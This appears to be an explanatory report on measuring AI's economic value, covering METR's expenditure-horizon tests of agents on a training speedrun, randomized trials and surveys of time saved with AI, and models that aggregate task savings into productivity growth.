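METR first estimated how many hours of human work an improvement takes. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 140 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, to find six improvements that together made training 9.8 percent faster. That is about 14 hours for each percent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every improvement from the code and discussions, then raised those estimates by 58 percent because they were too low for the six known cases. For the more recent part of the contest, the adjusted estimates came to about 16 hours for each percent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

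The labor needed for each 1 percent speedup stayed close to 16 hours while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Over that range, "make the program 1 percent faster" behaved much like a fixed task, even though no one can make the same improvement twice. METR had expected improvements to get harder to find, and doubts that the figure would stay constant over a wider range. The figure is probably too low, because it leaves out earlier research that contestants borrowed from and most of the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas. One contestant put that thinking and discussion at about 500 hours over a year.

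METR then let AI agents work on the program as it stood in March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Many apparent gains were noise, so METR ran the agents' solutions again to check them. The reruns showed that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had achieved nothing, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other models' horizons ranged from $600 to Opus 4.8's $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300.

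At $2,500 per percent, a horizon of $3,300 corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3 percent. The $3,300 is small next to the estimated $250,000 of human work that had gone into the contest. Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. The person who maintains the speedrun would have accepted changes worth 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes would have worked only for this exact accuracy target.

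Between 70 and 90 percent of the agents' spending went to experiments, because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips, which the agents used wastefully. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their improvements. METR thinks a more economical setup would lower the cost without changing the horizons much, since the agents' progress flattened after the first improvements.

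The assumed price of human work has a much larger effect:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
|---|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120 and reverses the order of the two models, so the dollar figures are weak evidence about how much research AI can take over. A much safer conclusion is that, in METR's setup, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could find real improvements, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 could not.

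The Decoder points out that METR's study didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, stronger models that have appeared since. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers all three in a related contest that counts training steps instead of time. Fable 5's best solution needed 2,726 steps, compared with 2,920 for Opus 5 and 3,018 for Opus 4.8. Steps can't be converted into an expenditure horizon, but the size of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 suggests that METR's figures are already out of date.

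An expenditure horizon exists only if people eventually overtake the AI as budgets grow. If an AI system beats people at every budget, there is no break-even point to report. Cost at a fixed score and cost per success would still work, because neither requires a comparison with people. METR recommends no single measure, but notes that human-relative cost also remains useful in that case, since it can keep rising from 10 to 100 or 1,000. Human-relative cost does require knowing what the work would cost if people did it. Once people have stopped doing the work, that number will come from old records or a guess, as it already does for most of METR's longest tasks.

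## How much human time does AI save on a given task?

The GDPval researchers calculated how much time an expert would save by letting a model try a task first. To measure the saving directly, researchers have to time people doing the same task with and without AI. If the task takes T₀ hours on average without AI and T₁ hours with it, then

time saving = 1 − T₁/T₀

Cutting a task from 60 minutes to 45 saves 25 percent of the time. Studies often report the increase in speed instead, which is easy to confuse with the time saved. Someone who works k times as fast saves 1 − 1/k of the time, so working three times as fast saves 67 percent.

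Comparing the task times of existing AI users with everyone else's gives a poor estimate, because the users may be faster anyway or have work that suits AI. In the ideal experiment, researchers assign AI at random, so that skill and task difficulty are similar on average with and without it. They can randomize by person or by task. Randomizing by person requires many participants, because people differ so much in speed. Randomizing by task lets researchers compare each person's times with and without AI, but participants have to be willing to do about half the tasks without it.

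The work also has to meet the same standard in both groups. Ideally, reviewers judge each result without knowing whether the person used AI, and timing continues until the result passes. Researchers can't just drop unfinished tasks, because if people with AI give up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks will overstate the time AI saves.

### From one chatbot to thirteen models

Early experiments mostly found that AI saved time. Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment on professional writing found that ChatGPT made people faster and improved their work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-support workers given an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, which means they spent about 13 percent less time on each issue. According to *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), newer and less skilled workers accounted for most of that gain.

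Each of these studies tested a single tool, so none could measure how the time saved changes as AI improves. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. Most came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and about 90 percent of applicants were rejected based on a screening survey. The tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendors' contracts, took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for a grade of at least 2 and $30 for a grade of 5 or more, so they had a reason to be quick and careful.

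People with AI earned $1.24 a minute before bonuses, compared with $0.69 for people without it. This gap may overstate the time AI saved, because average earnings per minute depend heavily on the fastest people. If two people each take 20 minutes over a $15 task, they each earn 75 cents a minute. If one takes 10 minutes and the other 30, their average time is the same, but their average earnings rise to a dollar a minute. Merali puts the average time at about 26 minutes for all participants and about 25 for those without AI, so the typical saving may have been much smaller than the cut of almost half that the earnings seem to imply.

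To estimate the effect of better models, Merali related the logarithm of the time taken to the model's release date. In simplified form, the result was

ln T = a − 0.0069m

where T is the time, a is a constant and m is the number of months from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the model's release. Over twelve months the logarithm falls by 0.083, so each year of model progress cut task time by about 8 percent, or two minutes on a 25-minute task. However, Merali entered the people without AI as m = 0. The slope therefore partly reflects the difference between having AI and not having it, as well as the difference between older and newer models.

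The time saving was smaller for what Merali calls agentic tasks, which require a series of actions in other software. In one, participants made a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailed it. Time on these tasks fell by 4.8 percent per year of model progress, compared with 10.7 percent for analysis and writing, and the 4.8 percent figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But participants used a chat window with limited access to tools, so they had to do most of the steps themselves. The result is therefore weak evidence about current agents, which can operate a spreadsheet directly.

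On the analysis and writing tasks, people with AI received an average grade of about 4.35 no matter how powerful their model was, so the speed they gained from better models didn't come from handing in worse work. The strongest models working alone averaged more than 6, so people who used those models apparently made good drafts worse.

### Developers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) timed work that people were going to do anyway, rather than tasks that a researcher had written, as in Merali's study. Researchers at METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

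Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting anything that would take more than two hours. For every task, they predicted how long it would take with AI and without it. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers received $150 an hour and recorded their own time on each task, and most also recorded their screens.

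Defining the tasks before the coin flip avoids a problem with counting lines of code or merged changes, which AI can increase without getting more done. The projects' usual reviewers enforced the quality standard, and the recorded time included any corrections they asked for.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Before any adjustment, tasks took 34 percent longer on average when the developers could use AI. By chance, those tasks were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made tasks take 19 percent longer, although almost everyone had expected it to save time.

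| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---:|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they needed 80 minutes with it, when they really needed 119. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the results (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it), and even the measured result comes from times they reported themselves, but they misjudged how much difference AI made. Nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who has just spent two hours on a task with AI has to imagine how long it would have taken without it.

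The recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. They warn against relying heavily on any single explanation, because the sample was too small to test them separately.

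The time AI saves on a task probably depends on how familiar the task is to the person who would otherwise do it. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well, and METR had already found that the maintainers of its own software fixed issues many times faster than contractors. A newcomer might have saved time with the same tools on the same task. A record of task hours should therefore specify the worker's experience as well as the product.

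The slowdown is weak evidence about AI today, since the models tested are almost two years old. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable models could speed up even these developers.

### Developers who wouldn't work without it

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, together supplying more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February (METR, 2026).

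| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a saving, but both intervals include zero. METR considers these data only very weak evidence of how much the developers' speed had changed, mainly because certain developers and tasks were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

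Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI would save 10 percent of the time on five of them and 80 percent on the other five, cutting the total from 10 hours to 5.5, or by 45 percent. If the developer keeps four of the tasks with 80 percent savings out of an experiment, the remaining six take 6 hours by hand and 4.7 with AI, so the measured saving is only 22 percent. Randomly assigning those six tasks to be done with or without AI can't correct for the four left out.

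METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates. That seems right, although developers withheld tasks because they expected AI to help, and the first trial had shown how wrong such expectations can be. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led developers to withhold more tasks by making it less attractive to work more slowly without AI.

Timing the work had also become harder. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each had taken. Others finished fewer of the tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none.

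### Trials of agents

More recent trials of agents give mixed results. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a very small company test in which robotics developers attempted six tasks with a time limit. On the first of two test days, developers with an agent completed 3 of 12 attempts in time, while those without AI completed 9 of 12. On one task, both developers with the agent ran out of time at 30 minutes, while the other two finished in 14 and 26 minutes. With so few people, a difference in skill could explain much of the gap. Average times would also understate any slowdown, because unfinished attempts were cut off at the time limit.

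The time saved can also depend on the worker's job. In a randomized trial of tools that turn written prompts into product designs, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* found that product managers saved time on the simpler tasks, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one. An average over both jobs could therefore show time savings or none, depending on the mix of people and tasks.

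*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a much larger field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in August 2024. The company randomly divided 647 customer-service workers into two groups, who dealt with about 681,000 chats in 17 days. One group handled every chat themselves. The other supervised an AI agent on the chats it could take and handled the rest. The setting is good for counting task hours because customers bring similar problems every day, and the supervisors' time can be counted along with everyone else's. But Alibaba began giving the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, so nobody could repeat the comparison there a year later.

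### The vanishing comparison group

The main threat to a long series of time-savings estimates is losing the comparison group. Researchers can measure T₁ every year by timing people as they normally work, but measuring T₀ requires people who are still able and willing to do the task without AI. As AI improves, people lose more time by working without it, so METR expects randomized trials to become more expensive.

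Volunteers who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, wanted to compare students who used a coding agent with students who wrote their own code. They thought a ban on AI would be too hard to enforce, so they gave the second group a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code. This kept participants from secretly using a stronger tool, but the study can't measure how much time AI saves compared with no AI at all.

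People may also get worse at working without AI. The 54 students in that study had up to 50 minutes to build a version of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Those with the agent worked faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, most of the agent group's advantage disappeared. This is evidence that people understand code less well when an agent writes it, but it doesn't show that they lose skills over months or years.

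If people do lose skills, the measured saving will grow even when AI stays the same. Suppose a report takes 60 minutes without AI and 30 with it, a saving of 50 percent. Five years later it still takes 30 minutes with AI, but people are out of practice and need 90 minutes without it. The saving is now 67 percent, although nobody produces reports any faster.

A record of task hours avoids this problem because it compares this year's hours with last year's and needs no group working without AI. In the example, it would correctly show no change after the first drop to 30 minutes. But it can't show how much of that drop came from AI rather than from a better template or more experienced staff. The two methods work best together, with trials at the beginning, while people still remember how to work without AI, and a record of hours afterwards.

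METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which researchers choose the tasks. Assigning tasks would prevent developers from holding back those that suit AI, but the tasks would be less realistic and some people could still refuse to take part. Researchers could also compare this year's AI with last year's, as Merali could with 13 models. More people would probably agree to work with an old model than with none. Researchers could then multiply the yearly changes, much as Nordhaus and his successors linked computer benchmarks, but they would have to run each comparison before the older model became unavailable.

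### Time saved on work nobody would have done

AI also changes which tasks people choose. If it makes one kind of work much faster, they will do more of it, including work that wasn't worth doing before. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) distinguishes the speedup on *old tasks*, which people did before AI, from the speedup on *new tasks*, which they choose once they have it. If a task takes t₀ hours without AI and t₁ hours with it, and people did x₀ of them before and do x₁ now, then

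speedup on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

speedup on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

where Σ means adding up over all kinds of task. METR's example is an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for code and does nothing for documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each, and now produces four documents and eight pieces of code. The old day's work would take 6 hours with AI instead of 8, so the speedup on old tasks is 33 percent. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, so the speedup on new tasks is 50 percent.

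The value of the engineer's work rises by an amount between these two figures. The lower figure leaves out the benefit of switching to the kind of work that now takes less time. The higher one counts the four extra pieces of code at a full hour each, though before AI the engineer didn't consider them worth an hour. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code, as METR assumes for illustration, it rises by 41 percent.

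The gap widens when AI makes a larger difference. METR also considers an engineer who once needed five hours for a piece of code and now needs one. The speedup is 67 percent on old tasks and 200 percent on new ones, while value rises by 124 percent. METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". For example, an academic might spend four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI. If the site would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the academic seems to work 3.9 times as fast. But the other 36 hours of work are no faster, and without AI the academic wouldn't have built the website.

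This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. The developers in the first METR trial didn't know, so the actual order could differ. The distinction still matters when researchers keep timing a fixed list of tasks from before AI. They measure the speedup on old tasks, which probably understates how much people gain overall, but the hours they count as saved are all hours that people used to work.

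### What people report

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and they generally find larger savings. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined usage data from Google's Gemini with a survey of 637 American and British scientists. The average saving they reported was just under seven hours a week, but it covers only those who reported a net saving, as Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out. The average for all 637 must be lower unless every one of them saved time. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026).

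Among the scientists who save time, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. For someone in this group who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. Whether to subtract it depends on how people understood the question, since some may have already subtracted it from the saving they reported. A timed trial wouldn't have this ambiguity, because the measured time would include checking.

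Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, but it can't be converted into a saving on any particular task, because it depends on how many tasks the scientists do with AI and whether they would have done them without it. They also put most of the saved time back into research, so their working hours may not have fallen.

Averages also hide large differences between workers. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026. Only a third both used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9 percent who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. The online sample wasn't random, and the result depends heavily on how accurately that 9 percent estimated their savings.

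Some evidence casts doubt on large estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much AI multiplied the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the wording. METR then looked closely at seven people who had given at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could examine public results of the work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

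Overconfidence accounts for only part of the difference between surveys and trials. Most of the relevant trials used AI from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the tools were better. METR knows of only one study that compared survey and trial measurements for the same people doing the same work. That was the trial with 16 developers, whose estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

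## How do savings on single tasks add up across an economy?

If AI halves the time it takes to write a sales report, the effect on national productivity depends mostly on how much of the nation's work is writing sales reports. A 90 percent saving on a rare task can matter less than a 5 percent saving on a common one. When economists use a simple rule to add up such savings from AI, their estimates of the extra growth in total factor productivity range from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to more than 1.

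### Who does each task

In 2003, the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane described jobs as collections of tasks. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and help them with problem-solving and communication. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed this idea into a model of a whole economy. In their model, making anything requires many tasks, and firms give each task to people or to machines, depending on which is cheaper. If a worker earns w an hour and completes a units in that time, and a machine costs r an hour and completes b units, the firm automates the task when

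r/b < w/a

A clerk who earns $30 an hour and processes 10 invoices an hour costs the firm $3 an invoice. If a machine can do the same work for $1 an invoice, the firm will switch.

Automation has opposing effects on the demand for labor. The clerks lose the work of processing invoices. But the firm's costs fall, so its customers buy more or have money left for other things, and someone has to produce what they buy. People also take on new tasks that didn't exist before. The net effect can be positive or negative, depending on how much the machine saves. If the machine costs $2.90 an invoice, the clerks lose just as much work as they would at $1, but the firm saves only 10 cents an invoice, which creates very little demand elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call inventions like this "so-so technologies".

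### Hulten's theorem

The rule for adding up savings goes back to a 1978 paper by Charles Hulten. In a competitive economy, the gain in total factor productivity is approximately

Σ sᵢcᵢ

where sᵢ is task i's share of all costs and cᵢ is the proportional fall in its cost. If an economy spends 2 percent of its money on a task and finds a way to do it 10 percent more cheaply, it can produce everything it did before with 0.2 percent fewer resources. We don't need to know where the freed resources go, because competition should already have made an extra hour of work about equally valuable everywhere.

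The same arithmetic works for hours. Suppose a task takes 2 percent of all the hours people work, and AI cuts those hours by 90 percent. What used to take 100 hours now takes 98.2, so output per hour rises by

1/0.982 − 1 ≈ 1.8 percent

If the change takes five years, that is less than 0.4 percent a year. This would be a very large change in how people work, since 2 percent of US employment is more than 3 million people. But its yearly effect on the national figures would be less than twice the size of the revision BLS made to average productivity growth in March 2026, which was 0.2 points.

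The gain in total factor productivity is smaller. If pay makes up about 60 percent of costs, the task accounts for 1.2 percent of them, and the saving is about 1.1 percent. Output per hour still rises by the full 1.8 percent if firms buy enough equipment for the freed workers to use in their next jobs.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He needed three inputs:

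- **The share of work that AI can affect.** Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had rated which tasks language models could speed up. Weighted by pay, their ratings implied 19.9 percent of American work.
- **The share of that work where using AI is worth the cost.** Maja Svanberg and colleagues had estimated this at 23 percent for computer vision, and Acemoglu applied their figure to all the affected tasks.
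- **The saving on each task.** The writing experiment by Noy and Zhang and the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggested labor savings of 40 and 14 percent, or 27 percent on average. Labor is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4 percent.

Multiplying the three gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

which is about 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu called this an upper limit because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder ones reduced the estimate to 0.53 percent. GDP would rise somewhat more because firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his range as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

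The 23 percent now looks much too low. It came from a study of vision systems that firms would have had to adapt to each job at considerable expense. A language model needs much less preparation and costs very little to run, though GDPval showed that firms still have to pay someone to check its work. The 19.9 percent is also out of date because it reflects what language models could help with in 2023, before agents could operate software and work on a task for hours.

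The 27 percent saving has held up better. In *Joules-to-GDP*, experts working with 2026 models took about 23 percent less time than experts without AI, and results in METR's trials with developers ranged from a slowdown to a modest saving. Savings can be much larger when AI does nearly all the work, as in the port of Bun. If AI could affect 40 percent of work, using it was cost-effective in 80 percent of those cases, and the saving stayed at 27 percent, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 4.6 percent over ten years, seven times his figure. Nearly all the disagreement is about what to put into the formula. Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his choices in 2024 and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year.

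### Hours inferred from conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used records of what people use AI for, rather than exposure ratings and a few experiments. Claude read 100,000 anonymized conversations from Anthropic's chat service and estimated how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. These estimates averaged 1.4 hours per task without AI, with a time saving of about 80 percent. In one extreme case, Claude estimated that users took 11 minutes to do curriculum development that would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours.

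The researchers then matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. They asked Claude to estimate how workers divide their time among these tasks. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code. The researchers weighted the gain on each task by its share of the occupation's time and the occupation's share of all wages. They assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations.

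If the whole economy adopted AI over ten years, the estimated savings would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, roughly doubling its recent rate. They would add about 1.1 points a year to total factor productivity growth, roughly 16 times Acemoglu's estimate. Software developers accounted for 19 percent of the gain, while restaurants and construction contributed little.

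Claude's estimates of time without AI did reasonably well in a test on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Their rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, although Claude saw only a title and a description. But Anthropic had no such test of Claude's estimates of time with AI, and the estimated saving depends on both. The developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their saving on work they had just done, so Claude could easily be far off when it has only a transcript.

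The estimate leaves out the time people spend checking and finishing the work after they close the chat. It also treats the conversations as typical of each task. If lawyers bring Claude only the memos that suit it, the method still applies the same saving to every memo in the country. Both choices make the result too high. Other choices make it too low, because Anthropic assumed that models would not improve for ten years and left out any gains from reorganizing firms or speeding up research. Anthropic describes the 1.8 points as an exercise based on current usage, not a forecast.

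### Large savings and bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes, and a cut of 80 or 90 percent in the time a task takes is not small. Anthropic measured the gain on each task as the logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with it. For a 5 percent saving, this is almost the same as the fraction of time saved, but for a large saving it is much higher. If a task takes 2 percent of hours and AI cuts its time by 90 percent, output per hour rises by 0.02 × ln 10, or 4.6 percent, using the logarithm, and by 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8 percent, using the fraction of time saved.

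The two results rest on different assumptions about what people do when a task takes less time. The result is 1.8 percent if they do no more of the task relative to everything else, and 4.6 percent if they keep spending the same share of their time on it and so do ten times as much. Economists describe this response with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

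Home inspection, one of Anthropic's examples, shows why the second assumption can fail. AI can help write the report, but the inspector still has to go to the house. Suppose a job takes five hours: one for driving, two for the inspection and two for the report. If AI cuts the writing time by 80 percent, the job takes 3.4 hours, and the inspector can do 47 percent more jobs. The logarithmic sum gives 0.4 × ln 5 = 0.64, which implies 90 percent more jobs. That is impossible, because even with an instant report the other three hours would limit the increase to 67 percent. The driving and the inspection are *bottlenecks*, tasks that the inspector can't skip and AI doesn't speed up.

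In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations and tried different values of σ for the tasks within each occupation. To account for failures, it also multiplied each saving by the share of conversations that Claude judged successful, which was 67 percent in the chat service and 49 percent for requests sent directly by other companies' software. The ranges below cover both sources.

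| Assumption | Extra labor productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---:|
| Original method (σ = 1) | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failures | 1.0–1.2 |
| Allowing for bottlenecks (σ = 0.5) | 0.7–0.9 |
| Allowing for both | 0.6–0.8 |
| Workers shift toward the tasks AI speeds up most (σ = 1.5) | 2.2–2.6 |
| Original method, including rarely seen tasks | about 5 |

The last row is the most troubling because its estimate depends on how often a task must appear before it counts. More tasks turn up at least occasionally as the number of conversations grows, so Anthropic had to set a minimum. It chose 200 conversations in a million because this reproduced the earlier 1.8 points. The match is therefore not independent support for either estimate. A minimum of 15 in a million would have given about 5 points.

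Of these figures, 0.6 to 0.8 is the most plausible for the models of late 2025, since most jobs include something like the drive to the house. But that range is already dated. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because people increasingly give Claude long tasks to work on as an agent. The human time is harder to estimate for these tasks, as METR found with developers who used agents.

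### Why infinite productivity can add so little

Jones and Tonetti apply the idea of bottlenecks, which they call weak links, to the whole economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts Jones's favorite illustration, the space shuttle Challenger, which had excellent engines but was destroyed in 1986 when a rubber seal called an O-ring failed.

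The history of computing supports this view. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that went to owners of computers and related equipment rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent. Businesses have far more computing power now, but its price fell faster than their use of it grew, as happens when σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital.

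They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by less than 1 percent with σ at 0.3. They put all cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer at a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 19 percent with σ at 0.3 (they give 18 percent).

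These figures are so small partly because "nothing else changes" implies that the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing else. If they moved into the remaining tasks and raised output there by a quarter, total output would be multiplied by 1.19 × 1.25, a gain of about 49 percent. That is still far from infinite, so the argument about weak links holds, but the 18 percent isn't a forecast of what would happen if AI could do all office work.

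### Where the freed hours go

Over time, work shifts toward whatever machines can't speed up. The economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Mozart's day. Musicians' pay still has to rise with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This effect, *Baumol's cost disease*, also applies to teaching and nursing.

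Equally large technical advances can add less and less to productivity. In the hypothetical economy below, people at first spend 50 hours making goods and 50 hours providing care, and they always want the two in the same proportions. Each advance halves the hours needed to make a given amount of goods.

| | Hours for goods | Hours for care | Care's share of hours | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
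| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50% | – |
| First advance | 25 | 50 | 67% | 33% |
| Second advance | 12.5 | 50 | 80% | 20% |
| Third advance | 6.25 | 50 | 89% | 11% |
| Fourth advance | 3.1 | 50 | 94% | 6% |

Keeping the original weight of 50 percent for goods would greatly overstate the later gains. But if people want much more of a service as it gets cheaper, as they did with light in the late nineteenth century, its weight can grow for a while, and using the old weight then understates the gain.

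Adding up savings on existing tasks also leaves out new tasks, which made up a third of the tasks in machine production in the 1890s. Acemoglu doubts that anyone knows yet what new work generative AI will create for people, according to MIT. Jones and Tonetti avoid the question by treating new methods as better ways to do old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti add that when every task is essential, a new one can reduce output. Checking AI-written code, for instance, takes hours that programmers used to spend on something else.

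Freed workers may also fail to find other work. In September 2026, Anthropic released a tool that lets people vary this assumption, along with how capable AI becomes and how fast firms adopt it. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the results for January 2030. American GDP would be $33.6 trillion without AI, $34.1 trillion in a modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in a substantial one and $44.4 trillion in an extreme one. The extreme case is 32 percent above the path without AI and requires growth of more than 9 percent a year. In that case, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact...* (2026). Measured output per hour would be very high despite these job losses.

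### How quickly the weak links disappear

The estimates by Acemoglu and Anthropic count the saving at the time AI takes over a task. Jones and Tonetti argue that most of the benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. In their model, a firm automates a task as soon as the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch saves nothing. If the cost of processing an invoice by machine then falls 10 percent a year, it goes from $3 to about $1.05 in ten years.

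To measure how much this mattered, they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in several American industries and judge what share machines had taken over by each date. For private business as a whole, they put the share at 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Combining these figures with official data, they estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Without further automation after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

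Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The claim that machines improve faster than people is still plausible, but the 87 percent figure is far too precise for data of this kind.

They also project the model forward. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite incomes are impossible, so the model no longer applies at that point,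 but the acceleration before it is meaningful.

Which path the economy takes depends mainly on the *automation rate* x, the share of the tasks still done by people that machines take over each year. Growth accelerates without limit when Φ is greater than 1, where

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

The 0.5 percent is how fast people improve at their tasks, and the 3 percent is the economy's initial growth rate. With σ at 0.3, the slow projection's automation rate of 1.7 percent puts Φ just below 1, and the fast projection's rate of 4 percent puts it at about 2. Growth accelerates if Φ is above 1, which takes an automation rate of about 1.75 percent, so a small error in the historical data could move the slow projection past that line. Even then, the acceleration would take many decades, because growth builds up gradually when Φ is close to 1.

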